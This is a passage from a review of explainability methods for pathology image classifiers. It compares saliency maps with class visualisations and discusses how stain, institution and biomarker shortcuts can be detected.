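Hägele and colleagues also compared the maps with labels for individual cells. A pathologist marked 1,803 cells in breast tissue, 3,961 in melanoma and 2,722 in lung, and the researchers tested whether cancer cells had higher relevance than everything else labelled. The AUC was clearly above 0.5, the value for random maps, in all three cancers. It was lowest for melanoma, where two of the five images contained lymphocytes that had invaded the tumour and received slight relevance. Excluding those two images raised the melanoma AUC to 0.94.

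The classifier may really use lymphocytes, since they often accompany tumours. But the score depends on both the map and the classifier, so if a classifier wrongly used lymphocytes, a faithful map would mark them and score lower. Random maps are also a weak baseline. Cancer nuclei are often larger and darker than others, so a network with random weights might also have scored above 0.5, as Graziani and colleagues' result suggests.

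### What pathologists make of the maps

Many studies evaluate heat maps by eye. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026), for instance, reports a notable overlap between the patches its model weighted most and the regions pathologists outlined. Such overlap is reassuring but reveals little about which cue the model uses inside the tumour, because almost any classifier that finds the tumour will favour patches there.

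In *Explaining and Evaluating Deep Tissue Classification by Visualizing Activations* (2022), Mohammed, Geppert and colleagues asked one experienced pathologist to judge Grad-CAM maps for 100 patches of colon tissue. The classifier, a VGG16, recognised seven kinds of tissue with 91.3 per cent accuracy. For each patch, the pathologist saw maps from four layers, chosen for their high Grad-CAM values. On correctly classified patches, an average of three of the four maps marked relevant structures. In a patch of mucosa, the lining of the colon, maps from two earlier layers marked the borders of the mucus-producing goblet cells, and maps from two later layers marked their interiors.

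Four saliency maps of the same decision can therefore differ considerably, and someone has to choose which layer to use. The reader's judgement of the maps is weak evidence about the classifier because there was only one reader, there was no map from a random network for comparison, and a pathologist would call little in a patch of mucosa irrelevant.

Maps can also confuse their users. *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) describes a diagnosis system that showed pathologists saliency maps alongside its detections. In some cases, the maps failed to explain the detection and left them puzzled. The study also notes that knowing where a possible finding lies may not be enough for a pathologist, who still has to decide whether it is real.

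In *The Explainability Paradox*, Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022) report what they call the first mixed-methods study of how people use explanations in digital pathology. Pathologists clearly preferred visual explanations, but the researchers also describe difficult dilemmas for developers and propose principles for safer designs. The pathologists' preference does not show that the visual explanations are correct. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues similarly warn that a powerful explanation can create too much trust, even though its purpose is to help the pathologist find the software's mistakes.

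Opinions also differ on how much explainability matters for clinical use. Innani and colleagues cite a consensus of 37 experts who rated performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. However, a performance test can miss a shortcut that is also present in the test data, and an explanation may be the first thing to reveal it.

### A stain shortcut seen through both methods

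A University of Chicago study found that networks trained on large cancer collections can easily identify which institution submitted a slide. According to UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts*, the networks then use the institution as a shortcut to predict the patient's outcome. Stain colour is one cue that could reveal the institution.

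Suppose that most tumour slides in the training data come from hospital A, whose stain makes nuclei especially blue, and compare two classifiers. One adds up how irregular each nucleus is, and the other adds up how blue each one is:

$$S_{\text{shape}} = \sum_i a_i, \qquad S_{\text{stain}} = \sum_i b_i,$$

with $a_i$ and $b_i$ between 0 and 1 for nucleus $i$. A tumour patch from hospital A has ten nuclei, all irregular and all very blue, so both classifiers give it a score of 10. A heat map that divides the score among the nuclei gives each of them 1 in both cases. The two maps are identical, and a pathologist would approve of both, because they mark the right nuclei.

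A tumour patch from hospital B might have ten equally irregular nuclei in a paler stain, so that $a_i = 1$ and $b_i = 0.2$. The shape classifier still gives 10, but the stain classifier gives 2. The stain classifier's map assigns 0.2 to every nucleus, but if the program scales the map so that the brightest nucleus is red, it again looks the same as the shape classifier's map. The developer could discover the problem from the scores of the two patches, but not from the coloured maps.

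Class visualisations should distinguish these two classifiers. The image for the shape classifier should contain irregular nuclei in no particular colour, and the image for the stain classifier should be full of blue, with no constraint on the shape of the nuclei. This is an inference, because none of the experiments described so far planted a stain shortcut in a tissue classifier and then tried both methods. The colour statistics of ImageNet could mute the blue, or another feature that raises the logit more could hide it.

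A classifier that uses both shape and stain is harder to judge. As in the earlier example of crowded glands, its class visualisation does not show how much each contributes to the prediction, or how many patients the reliance on stain affects. Converting 1,000 tumour patches from hospital A's stain to hospital B's might change 20 predictions in one classifier and 600 in another, even though their class visualisations look equally blue.

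### When one biomarker stands in for another

Some shortcuts rely on real biology. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* reports that Dawood and colleagues studied networks trained to predict a tumour's molecular features from H&E slides. The study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Study Warns AI Often Predicts Gene Mutations by Looking at Unrelated Traits* (2026). For example, a network trained to predict BRAF mutations may learn the signs of microsatellite instability, which often accompanies them, instead of the signs of the mutations themselves.

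The researchers exposed this by measuring accuracy within groups of similar patients, such as those whose tumours all had microsatellite instability, rather than by using heat maps or optimised images. Accuracy fell substantially within these groups, according to ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology*. *The Pathologist* notes that simple models using only a pathologist's tumour grade sometimes performed almost as well as the networks.

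Overall accuracy can be misleading. If 80 per cent of tumours with the mutation have microsatellite instability, against 10 per cent of those without it, a network that detects only the instability will correctly classify 80 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second. But it will predict the mutation in every tumour with the instability, whether or not the mutation is present.

Tumours with microsatellite instability often contain many lymphocytes. A saliency map for "BRAF mutated" would probably mark lymphocytes in a real patch, and a class visualisation would probably show many of them. Both would correctly identify the feature, but neither could show whether lymphocytes are a sign of the mutation itself or only of the instability, because that depends on how lymphocytes, the mutation and the instability occur together in patients.

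*Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* describes an earlier use of LRP, in which Seegerer and colleagues applied it to a network that predicted whether breast tumours had oestrogen receptors. The maps linked stroma with the presence of the receptors, and lymphocytes and high grade with their absence. Again, these links could be useful biological clues or stand-ins for something else, and according to the review, a larger study is needed to confirm them.

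### The two methods side by side

| | Class visualisation | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which patterns raise this class's logit? | Which parts of this patch affected its score? |
| Input needed | The network and its gradients, but no patch unless the prior uses some | A real patch, and usually the network's internals (occlusion needs only its outputs) |
| Cost | Thousands of forward and backward passes per image (8,192 for Gustav and colleagues) | One forward and backward pass for Grad-CAM, or 169 forward passes in the occlusion example |
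| Sensitive to | Random start, coordinates of the search, colour statistics, stopping point | Choice of method and layer, colour scaling, replacement for covered tissue |
| Typical error | The reader mistakes an effect of the prior for something learned, or assumes that a visible feature matters often | The reader sees the right nuclei and assumes that the classifier uses the right property of them |
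| Evidence in pathology | Case studies, mostly of channels | Planted and accidental faults (Hägele and colleagues), deletion tests, and judgements by pathologists |

The evidence for saliency maps is stronger for faults confined to one part of the image, because experimenters have planted a fault of this kind in tissue images and the maps found it. For faults that affect the whole image, such as a stain shift, neither method has had comparable success in tissue. In photographs, all the methods that construct or search for a trigger failed to find planted style triggers, which also covered the whole image, so the expected advantage of class visualisations for colour is still unproven.

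None of the studies described so far showed the same readers both class visualisations and heat maps for one tissue classifier. A study could do this by training several classifiers, some with a stain shortcut and some without, and giving pathologists class visualisations, heat maps, both, or only real patches with their scores. The pathologists would then predict how each classifier's score changes when a patch's stain is changed to match another hospital's. The condition with only real patches is an essential comparison, because real images did so well in the experiments with photographs.

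*Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* came closer than most studies to comparing the two methods, because it tested a heat map against a method that describes a class as a whole. On five convolutional networks that classify skin cancer, it compared Guided Grad-CAM with automated concept-based explanation (ACE), which extracts recurring visual patterns from real images. ACE made several kinds of bias visible, including one correlated with the class. The study concludes that ACE can reveal things the heat maps do not, and that using both has benefits. However, ACE uses pieces of real tissue, so its success may not carry over to optimised images. Guided Grad-CAM was also a weak baseline, because its maps changed little in Adebayo and colleagues' test.

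### Using both on one classifier

Optimised images and saliency maps can together suggest what to change in a patch and where. For example, a developer might have a tumour classifier built on UNI whose class visualisations all turn blue from several random starts, although the real patches with the highest and lowest tumour logits look unremarkable. If the images for the other classes turn equally blue, the cause may be the search settings or a shift that all the logits share, so the developer repeats the search with the mean logit subtracted and with colour statistics from tissue.

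If only the images optimised for the tumour class stay blue, the next step is to make saliency maps for real tumour patches, using a method that depends on the linear layer and the same colour scale for every patch. If the maps mark the nuclei, the developer may suspect that the classifier responds to how blue the nuclei are, and can test this by recolouring them without changing their shapes.

Recolouring the marked nuclei might lower the tumour logit from 5 to 1, while recolouring the same number of unmarked nuclei lowers it only to 4.5. This would be evidence that the classifier relies on the colour seen in the optimised image and on the nuclei marked in the saliency map. If the logit stayed at 5 in both cases, the suspicion would be wrong, at least for that patch. Repeating the test on several hundred patches from each hospital would show how often the stain changes a prediction. It would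 also identify patches in which the classifier uses the blue of the whole background, which a saliency map can't show as a distinct region.
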